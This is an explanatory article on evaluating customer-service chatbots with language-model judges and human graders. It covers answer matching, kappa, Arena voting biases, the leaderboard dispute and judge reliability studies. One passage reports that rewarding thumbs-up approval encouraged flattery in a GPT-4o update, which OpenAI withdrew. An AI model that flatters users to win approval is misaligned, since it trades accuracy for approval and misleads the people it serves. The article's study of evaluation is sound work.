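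This is good evidence that BLEU can guide training on general instructions when strong references are available. A training signal can be wrong quite often and still improve a model over thousands of examples. Errors matter more in grading, because the shop needs to know whether a particular customer got the right deadline, and BLEU disagreed with users on about one pair in four.

Chang and colleagues still needed a judge to show that BLEU had worked, and used GPT-4.1 mini in all four tests. The method also needs a good reference for every prompt. The shop can write references for its test questions, but live customers' questions don't come with them.

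### Asking a model only whether two answers match

A language model can do the comparison that word overlap does badly. In answer matching, the model is still a judge, but its task is much narrower. It receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides only whether the reply means the same as the reference.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much a reference answer helps a grader. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which, like Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. On difficult maths problems, DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference and 0.98 with one. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with a reference.

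A program can check maths answers, so the researchers also graded answers to science and general knowledge questions by hand. Recent matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Judges without a reference did worse, and in over 80% of their errors, the strongest of these judges passed answers that people had marked wrong. *ListQA* (2026) tests a matcher on questions whose answers are lists. The matcher agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 list items (kappa 0.793) and did better than a cut-off on the ROUGE score.

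Grading is easier with a reference because someone has already worked out the correct answer. To grade a reply about a deadline without one, a judge first has to find the right rule, identify the delivery date and count the days. With a reference, it only has to recognise that "a month from when it arrived" and "30 days from delivery" mean the same thing. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models given a reference could accurately grade answers to a question even when they had answered it wrongly themselves.

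The advantage disappears when many different answers are correct. If a customer asks for a collection slot, checking the proposed slot against the courier's calendar is easier than comparing it with a reference that names another slot. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of the questions, keeping only those that had a single correct answer and made sense without multiple-choice options. They did not test whether a model could fool the matcher by replying vaguely or listing several answers.

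Another risk is that the judge ignores the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told judges to grade against the reference they were given. On science questions with a random replacement, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance. It typically rejected replies that matched the false reference. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. GPT-5's accuracy fell much less, from 97.6% to 95.3%.

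In two generations of Qwen models, a larger matcher lost more accuracy than a smaller one when the references were false. Models of the same size also differed widely. On the science questions, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B scored 49.3% with false references, while the version that reasons before it answers scored 85.2%. A shop's return policy is less familiar to a model than a scientific fact, so the conflict between the reference and what the model knows may be weaker. Still, a shop with an unusual deadline, such as 17 days, should test whether the matcher passes correct replies that state it.

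### Small trained classifiers

A team that grades very large numbers of replies can train a small classifier, a model that only sorts texts into categories. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained one with 210 million parameters to decide whether an answer matches a reference. It takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor.

| Type of answer | Rules | Classifier only when the rules find no answer | Classifier on every answer |
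|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Found in a passage | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Maths | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

The middle column matters for any team that plans to send only the difficult cases to a better grader. Most of the rules' mistakes were on answers they appeared to have handled, so those answers never reached the better grader. The percentages measure agreement with a larger language model, which also supplied the training labels. That model agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time, so the classifier's true accuracy could be slightly different. The tests covered only English questions with verifiable answers.

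A classifier can also learn a single criterion from human labels, without any reference answer. *AI Evals* suggests using a small language model such as BERT, or a simple statistical method such as logistic regression, as long as the team checks the results against human labels. The returns shop could use a classifier to detect customers who want to speak to a person. Supervisors would label a few thousand messages, and the classifier could learn to catch requests like "is anybody real there?" that a keyword search misses. The shop would have to label new messages whenever customers' habits changed.

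Tact is a harder target, because it depends on the whole conversation and the supervisors may disagree about it.

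## Human grading and whose judgement it records

The second premise of the case for a language model judge is that the right people can tell whether a conversation meets a criterion but can't grade every conversation. It's usually easy to show that there are too many conversations to grade, but harder to decide who the right people are. Experts, paid crowdworkers and customers can give different verdicts on the same reply, and researchers call them all human labels.

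### What each grader can see

Experts know the subject and follow a rubric. For the returns shop they are the supervisors, and for a medical chatbot they would be physicians, like those who wrote the rubrics for the HealthBench test. Crowdworkers do short tasks for pay on an online platform, usually after reading brief instructions. Users grade a bot through votes, thumbs-up buttons and later behaviour, such as contacting the shop again. In the cracked lamp example, each would see something different:

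| Grader | The wrong deadline | The refund to the wrong card | Tact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Sees it, because she knows the policy | Sees it only if she opens the order record | Can apply the shop's standard |
| Crowdworker | Sees it only with the policy and delivery date to hand | Sees it only with the order record to hand | Can say how the reply reads to an outsider |
| Customer | Does not see it | Sees it, because she knows how she paid | Knows how the reply made her feel |

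The customer asked about the deadline because she didn't know it, so she can't tell that the bot got it wrong. If she posts the lamp by June 26, the date the bot's answer implied, she has no reason to notice the mistake. If she doesn't remember to post it until June 28, she may give up, although she still has two days left. In either case, the shop doesn't learn about the mistake from her.

Graders can also give too little weight to factual errors. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Asking for a separate rating of each quality significantly improved the language models' grading, particularly on accuracy, but the paper reports no significant improvement for the crowdworkers.

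### What users' reactions record

Few users press the feedback buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant. They rated 0.6% of the assistant's turns, and about 2% of conversations included a rating. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 conversations a week would get ratings on about 200 of them, all from customers who chose to respond.

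Customers choose whether to rate a chatbot, and that choice can badly distort the result. Suppose 100 of a shop's 1,000 customers are dissatisfied, and 10% of them press a feedback button, compared with 1% of the satisfied customers. The shop receives 10 thumbs down and 9 thumbs up, so 53% of the ratings are negative even though only 10% of customers are dissatisfied.

Customers' own messages provide more data. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the mood of each message that followed a reply, and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns. The model's labels matched those of human readers in 75% of a checked sample. However, a customer's mood doesn't show whether the reply was correct. Nam and colleagues note that users can be frustrated by a correct reply or satisfied with a subtly wrong one. A customer who wants a refund that the policy forbids may press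 thumbs down however well the bot treats her. Rewarding approval may also encourage flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. OpenAI thought thumbs-up data had contributed to the problem.

A customer who explains what is wrong can be far more useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise replies that users had criticised, both with and without the criticism. The larger model fixed the fault in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% with the criticism and 26% without it.

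The researchers then selected the cases where only the revision based on the criticism had fixed the fault. A judge that compared the two revisions without seeing the criticism preferred the fixed one in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are rough because a judge also decided whether each fault was fixed, and its decisions agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24). In a cleaner test with planted faults, agreement was higher (a kappa of 0.81), and the judge preferred the fixed reply in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

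The researchers left out about half of the original criticism because it reflected individual preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. The shop would have to sort its complaints the same way. Complaints are useful for finding failures to investigate, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often the bot fails.

### Two consistent panels that disagreed

Paying people to grade every reply avoids the problem of who chooses to respond, but the grades still depend on whom the developers pay and how those people work. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan had a judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, rate the same summaries, and correlated its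 scores with the experts' average and with the crowdworkers' average.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would probably have kept this judge if they had tested it against the experts, but would have rejected it if they had tested it against the crowdworkers instead.

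The judge's ability doesn't explain the gap. Narayanan tried six sizes of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never got above about 0.05. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

Each crowdworker agreed fairly well with the other four, so they were not clicking at random. On coherence, the reliability of the panel's average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, where 1 would mean no random error. A developer who checked only whether the graders were consistent would have accepted either panel.

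The experts and crowdworkers were responding to different things. The system that wrote the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on the quality being rated, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what chance would produce. The source article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so the crowdworkers were reacting to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common.

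Suppose five graders score two versions of a returns bot for tact. Each version answers the same two customers, one who has lost a wedding present in the post and one who wants a different colour. All five graders give both versions 2 out of 5 for the first conversation and 5 out of 5 for the second, because the first customer's story is sad. The graders agree perfectly, and a language model judge could match their scores, but the scores reflect the customer's situation and don't show which version is more tactful.

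The shop can test for this by slipping in replies from a deliberately brusque version of the bot. If the graders don't mark those replies down, their labels are useless for choosing a more tactful bot.

Narayanan's result comes from one dataset of news summaries, not conversations, and from one family of judges with one prompt template. Nobody knows why the panels diverged. Both had the same instructions, but the crowdworkers rated once, anonymously, while the experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's scores in the second. In the first round, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowdworkers did (0.41 against 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance). In the second round, the experts' agreement rose to 0.71. The procedure may matter as much as the expertise, and the experiment doesn't show that the experts were right.

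A 2021 study of machine translation found a similar split between professional translators and crowdworkers, who ranked the systems differently. It is hard to say how common such splits are, because only SummEval, of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, allowed this comparison on individual items.

### When two verdicts are both reasonable

A single supervisor can also find both verdicts reasonable for the same reply. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from a dispute between two graders who are each sure of their answer.

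Suppose a customer writes, "This is my third message. Is anyone there competent?" The bot replies, "Your $45 refund went through this morning and is on your gift card." A supervisor might pass the reply because it gives an angry customer what she wants without any fuss, or fail it because it ignores her two unanswered messages. If the rubric doesn't say whether an apology is necessary and the form offers only "pass" and "fail", the supervisor has to pick one, and the form doesn't record that she would have accepted the other.

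Requiring human graders to choose one verdict when either is reasonable can change which judge looks best. For example, out of 100 replies to angry customers, 50 might be clearly tactful, 20 clearly tactless and 30 open to either verdict. When the supervisors grading them have to choose, they grade those 30 as tactful.

| | 50 clearly tactful | 30 borderline | 20 clearly tactless |
|---|---|---|---|
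| Supervisors | Pass all | Pass all | Fail all |
| Judge A | Pass all | Fail all | Fail all |
| Judge B | Pass all | Pass all | Fail 10, pass 10 |

If the shop wants to review every reply that a reasonable person could call tactless, judge A is more useful than judge B, even though A matches the supervisors on 70 replies and B on 90. There are 50 replies that a reasonable person could call tactless, and A flags all of them while B flags 10. B passes half of the clearly tactless replies, whereas A never gives a verdict that the supervisors would call unreasonable.

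You can't detect the problem from the supervisors' 80 passes, because 80 clearly tactful replies would also have passed. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that when graders must choose one verdict, their choices show which verdicts they find reasonable only if the instructions say what to do when more than one applies.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that forced choices could lead developers to select a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one selected by the researchers' method. The judges resolved borderline cases differently. When rating the fluency of summaries, a judge that had chosen the negative verdict would also accept the positive one between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. The evidence about human graders is less certain because the datasets contained only their forced choices. The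 researchers had to simulate which other verdicts the graders would have accepted, under a range of assumptions.

The simplest remedy is a third verdict, "either is reasonable", with a rule for when to use it. The shop can then decide whether to review those replies or let them pass. If it already has thousands of pass or fail labels, supervisors can grade a small sample again and mark every verdict they find reasonable. In the simulations, grading 100 items both ways was almost as useful for choosing a judge as having complete data. Marking every reasonable verdict takes graders more effort per reply, and the method doesn't cover scores on a continuous scale.

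### Public votes on Arena

The best-known source of human verdicts on chatbots is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website. A visitor writes a message, sees replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one, a tie or "both are bad", with no rubric to follow. The site then reveals the models' names. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that voting is voluntary, so the data reflect who chooses to use the site and vote.

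Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Software finds the scores that best fit all the votes, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one.

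Voters also favour certain styles of presentation. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) adjusted the rankings for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. In a separate arena, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

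Correcting a ranking for style doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, because a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied about 137,000 votes from a French government arena. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, after they allowed for length, other formatting and vocabulary. Between otherwise equal answers, that means winning 52.6% of votes instead of 50%. The full correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the corrected ranking measured ability any better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

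Voters can have a position bias too. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons it had inserted into ordinary chats. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded a tendency that month to favour the reply on the left, which the operators corrected for. The French arena showed no such tendency.

Graders' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose among returning voters, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

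The data don't include the text of the questions, but the rise persisted after Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, content and difficulty. Pairwise verdicts therefore seem to stay more consistent over time than pass or fail labels. If the shop uses pass or fail labels, it should date them and have supervisors regrade the same 50 old conversations every few months. If the supervisors fail more of those conversations than before, their standard has become stricter.

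### The dispute over the leaderboard

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of favouring a few large companies. They analysed two million votes and 243 models. Their main complaint was that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the best result inflates the score even if the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical versions have a true score of 1,300, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest measured score will be about 1,320 on average.

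Singh and colleagues also found that proprietary models received 61.4% of the data. They found that the operators had removed 205 models without notice while officially listing only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits models to the site, and they say this experience prompted the study.

Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company. It estimated that private testing gains a model about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks to zero as fresh votes arrive. Eleven points would raise a model's chance of beating an equal from 50% to 51.6%. Arena also objected to the claim that training on its data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, because that result came from a separate test graded by a judge, with no human votes. That objection is fair, and the result doesn't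 show how much the same training would help on Arena itself.

Arena also objected to Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues estimate another 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, which brings their total to 38.5%, close to Arena's.

Fresh votes remove the luck in picking the best of 27 versions, but a developer still gains by picking the version that voters like most, which may not be the most accurate. In a statement on Llama 4 quoted by Willison (2025), Arena called the version that Meta had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder reports that Arena's operators see helping models to suit millions of people's preferences as "a positive thing". That position is defensible for a general assistant, but it doesn't help the returns shop,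 where a reply with the wrong deadline is a failure even if customers like it.

Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena marks the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, and publishes a list of retired models. Companies can still test several private versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to strictly limit the number of these versions and publish every score.

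### What to settle before testing a judge

A shop that wants people to grade its refund chatbot first has to decide whose judgement counts. To check whether the bot got the refund deadline right, it needs people who know the policy. It is less clear who should judge tact, because the customer is the person the bot might offend, but few customers give feedback, and those who do may be reacting to the refund decision rather than the tone. The shop could let supervisors judge tact and use complaints to correct their standard. If customers keep objecting to the tone of replies that the supervisors passed, the standard is probably wrong.

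The instructions should tell supervisors to read the whole conversation, grade tact separately from whether the customer got her money, and record a verdict before they see anyone else's. The rubric should settle borderline cases that keep coming up, such as whether a fast refund makes up for a missing apology. The judge should get the same rubric. Narayanan's judge worked from criteria worded differently from the human panels' instructions, so the judge and the panels were not applying quite the same standard.

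The shop also has to decide how much disagreement it will accept. Suppose two supervisors separately grade 100 conversations and agree on 88. They discuss the other 12 and trace 7 of the disagreements to a gap in the rubric and 1 to a careless mistake. They agree that either verdict is reasonable for the last 4. The shop fills the gap, has the supervisors regrade the affected conversations, and marks the last 4 as borderline. Either verdict from a judge should be accepted on the borderline conversations, but the judge should match the supervisors on the other 96.

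If the supervisors had agreed on only 60 of the 100, the shop would not be ready to test a judge, because two people who each passed half of the conversations at random would agree on about 50. The shop would have to rewrite the criterion, or split it into narrower ones such as "apologises for a delay that the shop caused", and have the supervisors grade again.

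## Agreement between a judge and human graders

The third premise in the case for a judge is that it agrees well enough with the right people. Once the shop's supervisors have settled what counts as tactful, they can grade a set of replies, run the judge on the same set and compare the verdicts. This shared set is called a calibration set. Scoring the comparison is harder, because a useless judge can agree with the supervisors 90% of the time.

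### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of replies on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose human graders pass 90 of 100 replies and fail 10, and a judge passes all 100. Raw agreement is 90%, even though the judge found none of the failures.

The formula for Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the raw agreement. The other term, p_e, is the agreement two graders would reach if each kept the same share of passes and fails but handed them out at random. Here the supervisors pass 90% of replies and the judge passes 100%, so by chance both would pass 0.9 × 1 = 90% and both would fail 0.1 × 0 = 0%. That makes p_e 0.9 and kappa (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

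The judge that checked 100 replies for wrong deadlines, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, does much better. It agreed with the supervisors on 88 replies. The judge flagged 24% of replies and the supervisors failed 20%, so chance agreement is 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 65.6%, and kappa is 0.65. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 100 replies, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.84.

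Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If only 5% of replies had a wrong deadline, the same judge's raw agreement would rise slightly to 89.5%, but its kappa would fall to 0.39. The judge would still be just as good at spotting wrong deadlines. The shop therefore shouldn't compare kappas from sets of replies with different failure rates, and it should report sensitivity and specificity as well.

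Those two rates also show which way a judge errs. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of a chatbot's answers to legal questions. The judge wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. Kappa works out at 0.74, compared with 0.88 between two researchers who graded separately. The judge caught 97% of the wrong answers but also failed 15% of the correct ones, for instance when an answer was accurate but not specific enough. A shop that sends flagged replies to a supervisor could accept these errors, but one that blocks them automatically would lose many good replies.

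### Where the claim that judges match people comes from

The best-known evidence comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose the better of two models' answers or called a tie, producing about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the researchers counted conflicting verdicts as a tie.

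| | First turn, ties left out | First turn, ties included | Second turn, ties left out | Second turn, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% | 82% | 67% |
| Two random graders | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4 could agree with people more often than they agreed with each other if it departed from the common view less often than they did. Suppose each person departs from that view on a random 10% of comparisons. Two people will then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a judge that always gave the common view would agree with each of them 90% of the time.

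The 85% figure became the standard argument for using a judge, but it leaves out ties, which are the hardest cases. In 484 of the 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4's verdicts and people's, at least one of the two verdicts was a tie. The percentages imply that GPT-4 and people agreed on only about a third of those. Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 agreed with users almost as often as GPT-4 did when ties were left out (83% against 87%), but ten points less often when they were included (54% against 64%).

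Many of the remaining comparisons were easy because the models differed greatly in quality. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. A team that compares this month's bot with last month's will probably see agreement near the low end of that range. If the two verdicts are equally common, 70% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.4.

When human graders disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its verdict. The graders found the verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. GPT-4's explanations may have included points the graders had missed, or they may simply have been persuasive.

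### Twenty-one judges on the same tests

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran a much larger comparison, with 21 judges and about 541,000 verdicts. They used MT-Bench, JudgeBench (in which one of the two answers is objectively correct) and RewardBench (which pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one). The judges came out between April 2024 and March 2026. The table shows seven of them.

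| Judge | MT-Bench, raw | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, raw | JudgeBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 0.451 | 75.1% | 0.487 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% | 0.392 | 65.6% | 0.271 |

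On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of the 21 judges, but it was 34 points below the model's raw agreement. For the other judges, the gap was up to 41 points. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. They describe MT-Bench's three verdicts (A, B or a tie) as balanced and argue that balance raises chance agreement.

Chance agreement between graders choosing among three equally likely verdicts can't fully explain why 84.9% raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.511. Chance agreement would then be a third, and kappa would be (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Chance agreement is higher when both graders favor the same verdict. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 69%, as would happen if there were two verdicts and each grader gave the more common one about four times in five.

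Most of the discrepancy probably arises because the raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Suppose people prefer reply A in 40 comparisons, prefer reply B in 40, and call 20 ties. If a judge never calls a tie and matches people on 68 of the 80 comparisons where they had a preference, its raw agreement is 85% without ties and 68% over all 100 comparisons. If the judge also picks A and B equally often, chance agreement over all 100 is 40%, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 0.47, which is close to what most of the judges scored.

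In the 2023 results, GPT-4's 66% agreement with ties included similarly gives a kappa of about 0.49 if chance agreement is one third. On the same assumption, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa corresponds to 67% raw agreement over all comparisons. About 18 points of its 34-point drop therefore come from including ties, and the other 16 from correcting for chance.

Something similar may be happening on JudgeBench, although its correct answers include no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 but lower kappa, and the difference is too large to come from chance agreement on one set of labels. Anyone who reports both measures should compute them on the same replies.

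A kappa of about 0.5 on MT-Bench is a reasonable result. By the same rough calculation, two people in the 2023 study had a kappa of about 0.45 on the first turn and 0.5 on the second. The best judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, so human disagreement limits how much a better model can raise the score. Kappa on MT-Bench was 0.451 for GPT-4o, 0.451 for GPT-4.1 and 0.457 for GPT-5.4. On JudgeBench, it nearly doubled across the same three models, from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606.

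A judge that does well on one kind of grading can do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. If the shop picked it because it matched people's preferences, the model might be a reasonable judge of tact but a poor judge of whether the policy supports the bot's claims.

### Correctness and what the judge can work out

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer in each of 350 pairs. The questions are college exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems, all with answers that a program can check. GPT-4o answered each question several times. *JudgeBench* kept the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style gives the judge little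 help. The judge sees each pair in both orders and scores only if it chooses the correct answer both times.

GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 50.9% of pairs with a plain prompt, and in 56.6% when told to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe the first result as no better than random guessing. That comparison holds for a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps its guess, but a judge that guessed again each time it saw the same pair would score only 25%. The test is also harder for the model that wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs written by GPT-4o and 44.8% on pairs it wrote itself.

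The researchers then asked four models to solve the same problems themselves.

| Model | Solved the problem | Picked the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

Overall scores for judging answers and solving problems are close because finding the mistake in a plausible answer often takes as much understanding as solving the problem. The scores differ more within each subject. GPT-4o was better at judging maths than at doing it (75.0% against 58.9%), but worse at judging code than at writing it (59.5% against 73.8%). Those figures come from only 56 maths problems and 42 programming problems.

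Judges have improved much since then. Norman and colleagues tested old and new models in the same way, and raw agreement with the correct answers was 66.7% for GPT-4o and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o scored higher there than in the original study, probably because each pair needed only one verdict. Several of the newer models might have scored higher if Norman and colleagues had not switched off or limited their built-in reasoning. In the original study, o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest.

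A current judge should therefore have little trouble calculating a return deadline, but it can still get the deadline wrong if it misreads the policy. Suppose the policy allows returns within "30 days from receipt", meaning from the day the customer receives the item, and the chatbot's model counts from the date printed on the receipt instead. If the shop uses the same model as its judge, the judge will probably misread the phrase in the same way and pass the wrong deadline. The shop could grade thousands of conversations with that judge without discovering the mistake.

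A judge can misgrade answers to a problem that it can solve. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 approved wrong answers to simple maths questions it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. In a test of ten questions, each with the answers shown in two orders, GPT-4 approved a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 6 when told to solve the problem before grading. It failed in only 3 when given, as a reference, a solution it had produced in a separate call. The sample is tiny and the model old, but adding a reference solution this way requires only one more call.

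The shop can improve on this by having its software calculate the deadline and put it in the judge's prompt. However, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that a judge with only a reference answer is limited by what the reference leaves out. If the reference says "June 30" and the bot correctly adds that faulty goods have a longer deadline, the judge may fail the reply because the reference doesn't mention faulty goods. To check such claims, the judge also needs the policy text.

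### Whether the judge repeats itself

A judge can give different verdicts on the same reply because language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

One study ran 17 of its judges three to five times on each comparison at temperature 0. Agreement between runs, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, where 1 means identical verdicts, so the judges were not perfectly repeatable even at that setting. If a shop's judge changes 3% of its verdicts between runs, that variation alone may explain a one-point difference between two versions of the bot.

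Repeatability doesn't measure whether a judge's verdicts are right. A faulty judge that passes every reply is perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.289, and it had the strongest position bias in the study.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports the same result for two small judge models that can run on local hardware. Nine people scored 300 replies from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every reply three times with the same rubric.

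| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score above the human average | 23 points | 10 points |

Human disagreement can't explain the low correlations, because the nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other. The judges did better on factual questions (0.59 and 0.68) than on writing (0.16 and 0.13). Both judges are old models, and the replies came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which writes far worse than any chatbot a shop would use, so current small judges may not be this poor. The results still show that a developer learns little from running a judge three times and getting the same score.

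Companies that host models sometimes update them without notice, so a judge that matched the supervisors in March may not match them in September. To detect such changes, the shop can keep its calibration set and rerun the judge on it every month, which takes no additional human time.

### A test for replacing a human grader

None of these measures comes with a pass mark. A kappa of 0.6 might be excellent for tact and poor for deadlines. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual human graders instead. If it represents the group about as well as one of its members does, it can stand in for a member. The test works like this:

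1. At least three people grade the same 50 to 100 replies, and so does the judge.
2. Set one person aside. For each reply, work out what share of the remaining people agree with the judge, and what share agree with the person set aside.
3. Count how often the judge does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. A draw counts for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the person's result, because the judge is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's result is significantly higher than what remains.
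5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

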